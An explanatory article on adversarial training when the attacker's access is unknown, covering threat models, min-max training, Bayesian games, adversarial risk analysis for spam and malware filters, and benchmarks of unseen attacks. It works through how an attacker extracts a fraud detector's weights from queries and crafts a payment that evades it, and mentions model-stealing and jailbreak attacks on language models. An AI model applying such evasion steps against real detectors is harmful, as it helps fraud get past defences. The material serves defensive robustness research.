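# Training Models on Simulated Attacks When the Attacker's Access Is Unknown

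## What attackers can see, and how training on attacks works

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer attacks its own model, collects the inputs on which the model fails, and trains it to handle them correctly. The method emerged around 2014 in research on image classifiers, and developers have since used it on malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models. How well it works depends on which attacks the developer simulates, but the developer often has to choose them knowing little about the real attackers.

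Suppose a payments company releases a fraud detector to the shops that use its service, and after some months fraudulent payments start to get through. Someone may have a leaked copy of the model and be working out on their own computer how to disguise each payment. A dishonest shop may be reading the risk score that the service returns with every payment and adjusting its next attempt. Or the fraudsters may see only "approved" or "declined" and keep trying. The company has only the payments that got through, which look much the same in all three cases.

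### Access levels

An attacker's access level is how much of the model the attacker can see or use. A full-access (white-box) attacker has the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and can compute gradients, which show how much the output would rise or fall for a small change in each input. A query-only (black-box) attacker can send inputs and see either a score or just the final answer. In a transfer attack, someone with no contact with the model builds an attack on a similar model, called a surrogate, and tries it on the target. A partial-access (grey-box) attacker knows more than a query-only attacker but doesn't have the weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights as grey-box. With a language model, a partial-access attacker might see the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word)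 or the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

Researchers disagree about which level of attacker access is realistic. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface ordinary users have. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) say in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge, "except perhaps for insiders", and that limited knowledge is the most common situation in security.

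In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) tell anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows how all of it works. This assumption comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that a system must not depend on the secrecy of its design, rather than from a forecast of what attackers will have. A defender may keep a small secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Model weights are a poor secret of this kind because replacing them means retraining the model, and a modest number of queries is enough to extract them from simple models.

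### What the attacker may change, and what it can spend

Besides not knowing the fraudster's access, the payments company does not know which details of a payment the fraudster can alter or how many attempts the fraudster can make. An attacker who sees more cannot necessarily do more, though people often assume so. An insider with the model's weights may control only the amount of the payment. Someone outside the company who sees only "declined" may still be able to rewrite every field and try ten thousand times. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what an attacker knows from what the attacker can alter, and notes that research often treats each as either present or absent. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds computational effort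 as a separate item.

The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an input that the attacker is allowed to submit. It needs a limit because an attacker who could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would always get the answer "dog", which would be correct. For images, researchers usually cap the change to each pixel. Carlini and colleagues point out that for malware the size of the change hardly matters, as long as the altered program still works as malware. A threat model specifies the perturbation set and the attacker's goal, access and budget. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

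The threat model is also needed to interpret the attack success rate (ASR), the figure that most studies report. ASR is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. An attack with an ASR of 1% per attempt breaks about 63% of test cases if the attacker gets a hundred independent attempts at each one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates directly across threat models or attack objectives, for much the same reason.

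A low ASR can come from a robust model or from a weak attack. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents the ASR alongside robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. For a model that makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, the ASR is one minus the robust accuracy. Computing robust accuracy exactly is usually infeasible, even for neural networks with a single hidden layer. Running an attack gives only an upper bound on it, because the attack may miss failures that a better one would find.

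### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, including its weights. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of allowed changes. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse, so the inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging allowed change. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of these worst-case losses over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution that the inputs and labels come from. In practice, the developer averages over the training data. The outer minimization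 selects the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

Training alternates between an inner and an outer step. For each batch of examples, the inner step holds the parameters fixed and searches for a change to each input that increases the loss. The outer step then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the altered inputs, using their correct labels. The search starts again on the next batch with the updated model, since changes that caused errors before the update may no longer do so.

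Adversarial training searches for changes that cause errors, which distinguishes it from adding random noise to the training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compared the two on handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misread 89.4% of digits altered using its gradients. Adversarial training reduced the error on such digits to 17.9%. Two control networks trained on random noise within the same limit per pixel still misread 86.2% and 90.4%. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce the inputs that would cause the network to fail.

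The formula has no term for what the attacker can see. The maximum is taken over every allowed change, whether or not a particular attacker would find the worst one. If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly and drive the loss close to zero, the model would resist both the holder of a leaked copy and the fraudster who sees only "declined", as long as they kept to $\mathcal{S}$. This is why Carlini and colleagues say that robustness to a full-access attacker implies robustness to a query-only one, but not the reverse.

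Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the developer runs a search procedure as a simulated attacker. The simulated attacker's access matters because a search that uses gradients will pass different examples to the outer step than one that uses only scores.

### A linear example

The inner problem has an exact answer when the classifier is linear. Suppose the fraud detector takes three numerical inputs with weights (2, −1, 0.5). It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and flags the payment if the total is above zero. A fraudulent payment scores 0.3, so the detector correctly flags it. The fraudster can change each input by up to 0.1 in either direction.

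Lowering the first input by 0.1 takes 0.2 off the score. Raising the second by the same amount takes off 0.1, because its weight is negative, and lowering the third takes off 0.05. Together these changes reduce the score by 0.35, to −0.05, and the payment goes through. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the largest possible drop is the size of the allowed change times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × 3.5. The fraudster needs to get all three directions right, because if the third input moves the wrong way, the score falls only to 0.05 and the detector still flags the payment.

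The drop grows with the number of inputs. With three hundred inputs of the same average weight, the fraudster could lower the score by 35 while changing no input by more than 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction for the classifier.

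How hard is the failing payment to find? A full-access attacker reads the signs of the weights and needs no queries at all.

An attacker who can see the model's scores needs four queries to find its three weights. The attacker first submits the unaltered payment, which scores 0.3. Raising each input by 0.1 in turn, while keeping the other two at their starting values, gives scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.35. These differ from 0.3 by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, and dividing each difference by 0.1 gives the weights 2, −1 and 0.5.

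An attacker who sees only "approved" or "declined" could try every combination of raising and lowering the inputs. That takes at most eight attempts here, compared with four queries for an attacker who sees scores, but each further input doubles the number of combinations. With 40 inputs there are over a trillion, while the attacker who sees scores needs 41 queries. A better method is to change one input at a time until the decision flips. In the example, it flips after lowering the first input by 0.15, raising the second by 0.3 or lowering the third by 0.6. The shorter the distance, the larger the input's weight. This method assumes that the attacker's test payments may go beyond the 0.1 limit. Each query returns only yes or no, so locating a flip to within 1% of the range searched takes about seven queries.

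Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured this gap in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, using linear models they had trained on public data. They recovered the weights in 41 queries on average when they could see scores, while Lowd and Meek's method, which is built on this kind of sliding search, took about 2,050 with answers only. Both counts are for copying a whole model, which is more than a fraudster needs for one payment.

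So access changed the effort needed to find the failure, about fiftyfold in those tests, but didn't affect whether the failure existed, which depends on the weights, the payment and the 0.1 limit. The effort can still matter in practice. A company that blocks a card after three declined payments would stop both of the querying fraudsters in the example, but that protection comes from the block, which does nothing against someone with a leaked copy.

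The outer step of adversarial training adjusts the weights and the constant to lower the loss on the worst altered version of the payment. With the logistic loss, the usual one for such a classifier, that loss is 0.718, compared with 0.554 for the unaltered payment. Once the payment's score exceeds 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, no allowed change can get it past the classifier, whatever the attacker sees. Adding 0.06 to the constant would be enough for this payment, but it would also raise the score of every honest payment, which is why the formula averages over all the data.

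### Why deep networks are less tidy

A deep network has no single set of weights that gives the worst direction in which to change an input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly around each input, so the gradient there would nearly give that direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this idea on networks made up of many linear pieces and found evidence against it. The original input and its altered version lay on different pieces, and the network's output was less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Even an attacker with full access therefore has to search, and may stop at a harmful change that isn't the worst one.

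It is hard to know how far short the search falls. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, a search that follows the gradient in small steps, from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at many different altered images with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They did not rule out rare, much worse changes that the search had missed. Attacks with less access found even fewer failures. Their network for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest full-access attack and 64% under transfer and other black-box attacks. The network's parameters were the same in both tests, so the 18-point gap comes from failures that the weaker attacks missed.

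More access does not always help an attacker find inputs that fool the model. Some defences cause gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker even though such inputs still exist close to the original ones.

The number of queries an attacker needs also stops following a simple rule. Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 queries per model to copy small neural networks from their outputs alone, and the copies still disagreed with the originals on 1 to 2% of inputs. Fooling a network takes far fewer queries than copying it, because the attacker needs only one input that the network gets wrong. According to NIST, recent query-only attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000.

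Language models fit this framework least well. Text is discrete, so an attack cannot change it in small steps along a gradient, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. $\mathcal{S}$ is hard to write down because there is no agreed measure of the distance between prompts. The loss is also hard to define because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues reported in early 2025 that automated attacks, even those with full access to the weights, often failed against undefended models, and that people writing prompts by hand did better. A failed automated attack was therefore weak evidence at the time that a language model was safe.

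## Deciding which attackers to simulate

To start adversarial training, a developer has to choose a search procedure for the inner step, which determines the attacker it imitates. The payments company can make this choice in three ways without knowing who is behind the fraud. It can prepare for the attacker with the most access. It can list the possible types of attacker, estimate how likely each one is, and pick the model that does best on average. Or it can work out what an attacker would want and believe, and simulate the attacks they would choose.

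### Choosing between two models

Suppose the company has trained two versions of its detector and measured how often each lets an attacker's payment through. The numbers are invented.

| | Error against a full-access attacker | Error against a query-only attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 20% |
| Model B | 70% | 12% |

A company that prepares for the worst case picks model A, because its error rate under full access is 45%, compared with 70% for model B. To choose by the average, the company needs the probability $p$ that the attacker has full access. The average error in per cent is $20 + 25p$ for model A and $12 + 58p$ for model B, so model A is better when $p$ is more than about 24%. If $p$ is 10%, the average error is 22.5% for model A and 17.8% for model B; if $p$ is 40%, it is 30% for model A and 35.2% for model B. A company that can only say that $p$ is between 10% and 40%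 therefore can't use the average to choose between the models.

The threshold also depends on how much damage each attacker does. If a mistake against someone with a leaked copy does ten times as much damage as a mistake against someone who can only send queries, model A has the lower expected damage once full access is more than about 3% likely.

These averages treat $p$ as fixed, but attackers may react to the company's choice. A leaked copy raises a fraudster's success rate by 25 percentage points against model A and by 58 against model B. If copies are for sale, fraudsters have more reason to buy a copy of model B, so choosing B because leaks seem unlikely could make leaks more likely. To allow for this, the company needs to model how attackers decide.

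### Attacker types in a Bayesian game

One such model, from game theory, is the Bayesian game, in which players assign probabilities to what they don't know about each other. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) uses a game of this kind to model the detection of spam, fraud and intrusions. Each attacker has a type, which determines what the attacker gains if a given input gets through and what the attacker loses if the defender catches it. The defender doesn't know the type but assigns a probability $p_i$ to each type $i$. The defender loses what the attacker gains, and also incurs a loss for every legitimate input it flags.

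At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender's equilibrium strategy then solves

$$\max_{d}\; \sum_i p_i \Big[\, \min_{s_i}\, D_i(s_i, d) \,\Big]$$

Here $d$ is the defender's strategy, $s_i$ is the strategy of an attacker of type $i$, and $D_i$ is the defender's payoff against that type. The defender averages its payoff over the types but assumes that each type responds in the most damaging way. Both sides choose partly at random, because either can exploit a predictable opponent.

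The defender in this game may use any rule that flags some inputs and passes the rest. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible inputs and therefore $2^{1024}$ possible rules. Roussillon and Loiseau avoid searching through these rules by working with the probability that the defender flags each input. They prove that the best strategy depends on only a few parameters.

The basic version of the game requires both players to know the proportion of inputs that are attacks, the distribution of legitimate inputs, and every type's gains and losses. Only the attacker's type is secret. The defender can learn some of the shared information from labelled data, but it still needs to know the most and the least that each type could gain.

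The types differ in their payoffs rather than their access. Rios Insua and colleagues represent access by the order of play. A full-access attacker moves after seeing the defender's choice, while a black-box attacker moves without seeing it. A grey-box attacker also moves second, but the defender has some private information. The black-box case is a better fit for an attacker who has no contact with the model than for one who queries it, because each answer reveals something about the defender's choice.

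Rios Insua and colleagues object to games with types because both players have to start from the same probabilities over those types, and everyone has to know this. The payments company and the fraudsters have never shared their estimates, and the fraudsters have good reason to hide what they know.

### Simulating the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis does not assume that the attacker and defender share knowledge. It is a method for the defender alone, who treats the attacker's choice as uncertain and forecasts it by simulating the attacker's decision.

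*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) traces the problem to a spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues designed in 2004. They first built a filter for unaltered email, then computed the lowest-cost change that would get each spam message past it, and finally worked out the best filter against those changes. Each step assumed that the two sides knew all of each other's costs and probabilities, which Dalvi and colleagues themselves questioned.

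Ignoring the attacker is no better. Gallego Alcalá tested four ordinary classifiers on a public collection of 4,601 emails, using only which of 54 words each email contained. On unaltered email, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was the most accurate at 94.6%, and naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence, was the least accurate at 89.1%. When he altered the spam to evade detection, the ranking of all four reversed, with naive Bayes first at 77.4% and the random forest last at 66.3%.

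Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, applied adversarial risk analysis to the same emails. Their spammer could add one word to a message, typically a word that is common in legitimate email, or leave the message alone. The method has four steps:

1. The defender writes down the spammer's decision. For each possible change, the spammer considers the gain if the message gets through, the loss if the filter catches it, the cost of the change, and the chance of being caught.
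2. The defender doesn't know these quantities, so it puts a probability distribution on each one.
3. The defender draws a value from every distribution, which gives one imaginary spammer, and finds the change that this spammer would prefer. It repeats this many times, 1,000 in some of the experiments.
4. The share of imaginary spammers who choose a change is the estimated probability that a real spammer would make it.

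In symbols, an imaginary spammer with message $x$ chooses

$$A^*(x) = \arg\max_a \big[\, U(\text{caught}, a)\, P_a + U(\text{through}, a)\,(1 - P_a) \,\big]$$

where $U$ is the spammer's utility after costs and $P_a$ is the probability of being caught that the spammer expects after change $a$. Both are random, because the defender is unsure of them. For the cost of adding a word, for example, Naveiro and colleagues used any value from 0.4 to 0.6 with equal probability, against an average gain of 5 from a message that gets through.

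$P_a$ is the hardest part to specify because it depends on what the spammer thinks the filter will do, which depends on what the spammer thinks the filter's designer expects spammers to do, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress by centring $P_a$ on the filter's estimated probability that the altered message is spam, with an adjustable spread.

To see how the filter uses the simulation, suppose that half of all email is spam. Suppose also that, among unaltered messages, 2% of spam contains "prize" but not "meeting", while 0.1% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate email contain both words. When a message with both words arrives, an ordinary filter compares 0.1% with 0.2% and lets it through. But if 70% of simulated spammers whose message contains "prize" but not "meeting" would add "meeting", these disguised messages make up 0.7 × 2% = 1.4% of spam. That is well above 0.2%,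 so the new filter flags the message.

The simulation also makes undisguised messages look less suspicious. Suppose only 5% of the simulated spammers would leave their "prize" message unchanged. The filter's estimate of how much spam looks like this then falls to 0.1%, from the 2% an ordinary filter would use. If 0.3% of legitimate email looks the same, an ordinary filter would flag a plain "prize" message, but this filter lets it through. This helps honest senders, but it also helps spammers who don't disguise their messages.

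### How well the forecasts worked

On attacked email, the new filter classified 91.9% of messages correctly, compared with 76.1% for naive Bayes. It missed 17.7% of the spam, while naive Bayes missed about half. Its accuracy was also higher than the 88.6% that Rios Insua and colleagues give for naive Bayes on clean email, partly because it wrongly flagged fewer legitimate messages. When spammers could add two words, the new filter classified 90.4% of messages correctly and naive Bayes 72.4%. On two other collections of email, naive Bayes missed every spam message under the two-word attack, while the new filter missed 30.5% in one and 5.7% in the other.

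In the main experiment, Naveiro and colleagues set the spammer's true gains and costs to the averages of the defender's distributions, so the defender's guesses were right on average. A real company can't count on that. In a further test, they moved the spammer's beliefs about being caught away from the values the defender had assumed, and compared their filter with a game-theoretic version that fixed those beliefs at a single value. The two filters did about equally well when the spammer behaved almost as expected and their filter assumed little uncertainty. Their filter did worse when it assumed too much uncertainty. When the spammer's beliefs were far from the assumed ones, their filter did better than the game-theoretic version, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. The test didn't cover spammers who had different goals or could make changes outside the defender's list.

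*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks: A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to malware. The classifier used 76 yes-or-no features to sort programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software. To classify a program that might have been altered, Gallego and colleagues drew programs at random from a model of the clean data and simulated what an attacker would do to each one. They kept the originals whose altered versions closely resembled the program being classified, and averaged the classifier's predictions over them.

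The undefended classifier was right 68% of the time on clean programs and 52% of the time when an attacker could change one feature. Adversarial risk analysis raised accuracy under attack to 66%. Gallego and colleagues also tried a simpler defence that treated every program one change away as an equally likely original, but it scored 52%, the same as no defence. Knowing which changes were possible didn't help in this test without a forecast of which ones the attacker would prefer. As with the spam filter, Gallego and colleagues centred the defender's distributions on the attacker's true values. They also tested the defence only against changes to a single feature, while the undefended classifier fell to 42% in a separate test where the attacker could change four.

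### Moving the simulation into training

Both of these defences simulate attackers each time an input arrives, which is slow. If a spammer could add or remove any of the 54 words, each message would have about 18 quadrillion possible originals. Naveiro and colleagues sped up their filter by sampling from them. A sample half the size of the full set typically halved the running time and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%. Photographs have far too many possible originals for the approach to work.

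For neural networks, Gallego and colleagues therefore simulated the attacks during training. Ordinary adversarial training looks for one damaging change to each image, but they drew the size and number of the attacker's steps at random and added noise to each step, so that the attacks varied in strength and direction. They also trained several copies of the network with slightly different weights and attacked each one, to represent an attacker who is unsure of the model's weights.

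They tested a small network on handwritten digits against two gradient-based attacks and reported that it was substantially more robust than a network given ordinary adversarial training. The result is hard to attribute to uncertainty about the attacker alone, because their training objective also rewarded the network for giving an image and its altered version similar scores and similar probabilities of occurring, which ordinary adversarial training does not do. Both attacks had full access to the network, so the experiment does not show how robust it would be against an attacker who could only send queries.

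The simulated attackers all used gradients as well. They were uncertain about which weights they faced, much as in a transfer attack. To represent a fraudster who sees only "approved" or "declined", a developer would have to simulate a search that uses only those answers.

### What the defender has to know

The approaches demand different things of the defender, and each makes its own assumption about the attacker.

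| Approach | What the defender has to specify | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest access | The allowed changes | Finds the most damaging allowed change |
| Weighted average | The allowed changes, the attacker types and their probabilities | Does not react to the choice of model |
| Bayesian game | The possible inputs, the types, their probabilities and their payoffs | Shares the defender's knowledge and responds as well as possible |
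| Adversarial risk analysis | The allowed changes, and distributions over the attacker's goals and beliefs | Picks the change with the highest expected utility |

A defender who faces the same opponent repeatedly can improve its probabilities. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that starts with several models of its opponent and, after each move, gives more weight to the model that predicted the move. The payments company could do the same with its attacker types, but only if they leave different traces. A fraudster working from a leaked copy might succeed at the first attempt, while one who sees only "declined" would fail many times first. To tell them apart, the company would need records of failed payments as well as successful ones.

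The strongest-access approach is attractive to a defender who has no basis for assigning probabilities, because it doesn't need them. But all four approaches depend on the list of allowed changes or possible inputs, and none of them helps the defender write that list.

### When full access covers the other attackers

If a developer could solve the min-max problem exactly, training against an attacker with full access would also cover every attacker with less access. In practice, this coverage requires a simulated attacker that searches well and is allowed to make all the changes that real attackers make.

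A gradient search can miss attacks that a cruder method finds. Gallego Alcalá notes that training against gradient attacks does not fully protect neural networks, and gives the example of the one-pixel attack, which uses a global search instead of the gradient to find a single pixel to change. With gradient masking, the developer may train against a weaker attacker than an outsider who can query the model many times.

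The second requirement fails even if the search is perfect. The company prepared its linear fraud detector, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, for an attacker who knows every weight but can change each input by at most 0.1. Adding 0.06 to the detector's constant raised the fraudulent payment's score from 0.3 to 0.36, which is enough to withstand that attacker. But a fraudster who knows none of the weights, and sees only "approved" or "declined", may be able to lower the first input by 0.2. That reduces the score by 0.4, to −0.04, and the payment goes through.

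With images, the usual cap on how much each pixel can change keeps people from noticing the attack, but real attackers may not care about being subtle. Rios Insua and colleagues mention a printed circular sticker that fools image classifiers. The sticker completely changes a small part of the picture, which a small cap on every pixel rules out.

### Learning without a description of the allowed changes

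In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied whether a learner can withstand attacks without a description of the perturbation set, which is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. The learner can submit a classifier and a labelled example to an attack program, called an oracle. A perfect oracle either returns an allowed change that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that there isn't one.

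Their simplest algorithm goes through the training examples and queries the oracle on each one. Whenever the oracle returns a failure, the algorithm passes the altered example and its correct label to a learner that updates its classifier after every mistake. It stops after going through all the examples without a failure.

Whether it ever stops depends on the Littlestone dimension of the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. This is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by presenting examples one at a time, provided that some classifier in the set labels them all correctly. Suppose a detector flags every payment above some limit, and there are 1,024 possible limits. A learner that always guesses the middle of the remaining limits rules out half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes, and the Littlestone dimension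 is 10.

Montasser and colleagues proved that the algorithm needs at most the following number of examples $m$ and oracle calls $T$:

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad T = m \cdot \mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H})$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers and $\mathrm{lit}(\mathcal{H})$ is its Littlestone dimension. The $O$ omits a constant factor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting classifier fails on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples, even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each one. The algorithm makes one call per example in each pass, and every pass except the last includes at least one mistake, which gives the number of calls. The guarantee holds for any perturbation set, as long as some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ withstands all of its changes.

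A second algorithm can use fewer examples. The number it needs depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible combination, and on a related quantity called the dual VC dimension. In the example with payment limits, the VC dimension is only 1, however many limits there are. But the algorithm needs a huge number of oracle calls, which grows exponentially with the product of the two dimensions' squares. If both dimensions are 4, the exponent is 256 before constants and logarithms.

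No algorithm can avoid the calls altogether. With 1,024 payment limits, any learner needs about five calls in some cases, even if it knows exactly how legitimate and fraudulent payments are distributed, because data about payments doesn't show which changes a fraudster can make. Montasser and colleagues show that learning with a perfect oracle is possible only when the Littlestone dimension is finite. If the limit could be any real number, the dimension would be infinite and no fixed number of calls would be enough.

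The guarantee weakens when no classifier in the set is perfectly robust. The simple method for that case has an error of at most about twice the lowest achievable error. If the best classifier fails on 20% of examples under attack, the bound is about 40%.

Real attack programs such as projected gradient descent are not perfect oracles, because they can miss failures and so can't confirm that none exist. Whoever writes a perfect oracle also needs an exact description of the perturbation set (the allowed changes), even though the learner doesn't, and nobody can write one for a set such as "all images that look the same to a person". The result still makes it easier to add attackers, because a developer with a perfect oracle for each of several perturbation sets can cover all of them by calling each oracle in turn, without redesigning the training.

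When the attack program was imperfect, Montasser and colleagues could guarantee robustness only to that program, so a stronger attack on the same classifier could succeed far more often. Their method keeps updating the classifier until one version survives a long enough run of attacks. It again needs a number of examples and program calls that depends mainly on the Littlestone dimension. The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the set withstands every attack from the program and that the program doesn't adapt over time.

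They obtained a broader guarantee for a defender who keeps learning after release. If the defender sees the altered input and its correct label after each successful attack and updates the model, the total number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension. This holds for any attack method, even if the attacker always knows the current model, provided that some classifier in the set withstands every attack. For the payments company, each successful attack would be a real fraud that it had to discover and pay for.

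Montasser and colleagues left open the question of when training against one attacker guarantees robustness to a different one. Without such a guarantee, a developer has to test the trained model with attacks that were not used in training.

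## Reserving unseen attacks for the test before training begins

A held-out attack is a method that the developer keeps out of training and tuning and uses to test the finished model. If the model resists it, the robustness from training has carried over to a new method. Researchers call this robustness transfer, which is different from a transfer attack.

### Why the choice comes first

The payments company should choose its held-out attacks before it trains the detector. If it waits, it may leave out the attacks that the detector fails against. Even an honest company can mislead itself if it uses a held-out attack to choose between versions of the detector. Suppose it trains 20 versions, and the attack gets 30% of fraudulent payments past each one. The company tests each version on 100 of these payments and keeps the one with the lowest ASR. By luck alone, that version would show an ASR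 of about 21%, but on a new sample of payments its ASR would return to about 30%.

If the versions really differ, picking the best one favours whatever helps against that attack. The attack has then influenced the model, even though no training example came from it. The company therefore needs separate attacks for training, for tuning (choosing settings such as the strength of the training attacks) and for a single test at the end.

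The company should reserve the attack procedure rather than a file of altered payments, so it can run a new search against the finished detector. Even a new search may miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack, designed against this defence, would find.

### What counts as unseen

A test can be new in several ways. Suppose the company trained its detector with a gradient search that changes each input by at most 0.1.

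| What is new in the test | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The payments | The same search, run on payments from outside the training data | The detector fits its training payments too closely |
| The attack, within a known family | A gradient search that changes each input by up to 0.2 | The robustness stops near the strength used in training |
| The family | Splitting one payment into several smaller ones | Training did not prepare the detector for this kind of change |
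| The attacker's access | A search within the 0.1 limit that sees only "approved" or "declined" | The gradient search missed failures, perhaps because of gradient masking |

A developer who reports only that a model resisted "unseen attacks" could mean any of these. A test on new payments is the easiest to pass and gives the least evidence of how the model would handle a fraudster with a different method.

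Attacks with different names can be very similar. Projected gradient descent and the single gradient step that Goodfellow and colleagues used both change pixels within the same limit, so training on one and testing on the other doesn't test the model against a new family. For each attack, the company can write down what the attack changes, by how much, how it searches, and what access it needs. To test a new family, it should put all attacks that make the same kind of change on the same side of the split between training and test.

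The company needs to compare different kinds of access separately, keeping the allowed changes the same. If it tests a query-only attacker who can also make larger changes, it won't know whether a failure came from the search or from the size of the changes.

Researchers can't reliably tell in advance which attack families are close to each other, so they have to measure which attacks a defence resists. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, observes that even when researchers know that a defence resists one attack, they have little understanding of which others it will resist.

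### Thirty-two attacks of five types

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran 32 attacks against image classifiers, using five types of attack at six or seven strengths each. Three types limit the changes to an image's pixel values: $L_\infty$ caps the largest change, $L_1$ the sum of the changes, and $L_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. The JPEG attack alters the numbers that the JPEG format uses to encode a picture, and the elastic attack bends and stretches the picture.

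Kang and colleagues trained networks against each type of attack at a range of strengths, using 100 classes from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They then tested every network against every attack. All the attacks used gradients, so the study compared kinds of change rather than levels of access. For most types, the search took 10 steps in training and 50 in testing, to make sure the test attacks had finished searching.

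Training on strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against those attacks but lowered it against all the other types. Training on $L_2$ attacks instead of the usual $L_\infty$ attacks slightly lowered accuracy against $L_\infty$ attacks but raised it against all the other types.

These comparisons depend on which attack strengths the researcher picks. A limit of 8 on how much each pixel's value may change is not comparable to a limit of 8 on how far pixels may move. Kang and colleagues therefore chose a range of strengths for each type of attack. At the weakest strength, a network trained on the attack should be about as accurate against it as an ordinary network is on unaltered images. At the strongest, the attack should either cause many errors even after training or distort the image enough to confuse people. When they deliberately cut the ranges unevenly, the $L_1$ and elastic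 attacks looked stronger than they had in the full results.

### The unforeseen-attack benchmark

The same line of work led to a benchmark with a score called UAR, for Unforeseen Attack Robustness. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) describes how it works. The researcher attacks a model with a method that its developer did not use in training, at several strengths, and compares its accuracy with that of models trained on that method:

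$$\mathrm{UAR}(A, M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_k \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M_A)}$$

$A$ is the attack, $M$ is the model under test and $\varepsilon_k$ is one of the attack strengths. $M_A$ is a model trained on $A$, and the researcher may use a different one at each strength. A score near 100 means that $M$ does about as well as a model whose developer knew the attack in advance.

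Suppose a model classifies 60%, 30% and 15% of images correctly at three strengths of an unseen attack, while models trained on that attack reach 80%, 70% and 60%. The first set of accuracies sums to 105 and the second to 210, so the UAR is 100 × 105/210 = 50. If the models trained on the attack had reached only 60%, 40% and 20%, the same model would score 87.5. Dividing by their accuracies adjusts for how hard the attack is to resist. The range of strengths also matters, because in the first case using only the weakest strength would give a UAR of 75 and using only the strongest would give 25.

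OpenAI reported that robustness from adversarial training did not transfer broadly to unseen attacks. In one example, training against increasingly strong $L_\infty$ attacks at first raised accuracy against both $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks. With further training, accuracy fell against $L_1$ attacks but stayed about the same against $L_\infty$ attacks. A developer who tested only with $L_\infty$ attacks would have missed this drop.

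A later version of the benchmark paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), replaced UAR with UA2, the plain average of a model's accuracy under eight attacks at medium strength. Low and high strengths have separate scores. Researchers no longer have to train reference models for every attack. But a low score can now mean either that the defence is weak or that the attacks are hard for any model, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same attacks.

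The later version also has stricter rules for developers. Kaufmann and colleagues built 19 attacks, kept eight for the test and left the other eleven for tuning defences and for fuller tests. Developers may not use the eight test attacks to build their defences, and must let the attacker compute gradients. Every simulated attacker has full access to the model, so the benchmark measures transfer to new kinds of change but not to new levels of access.

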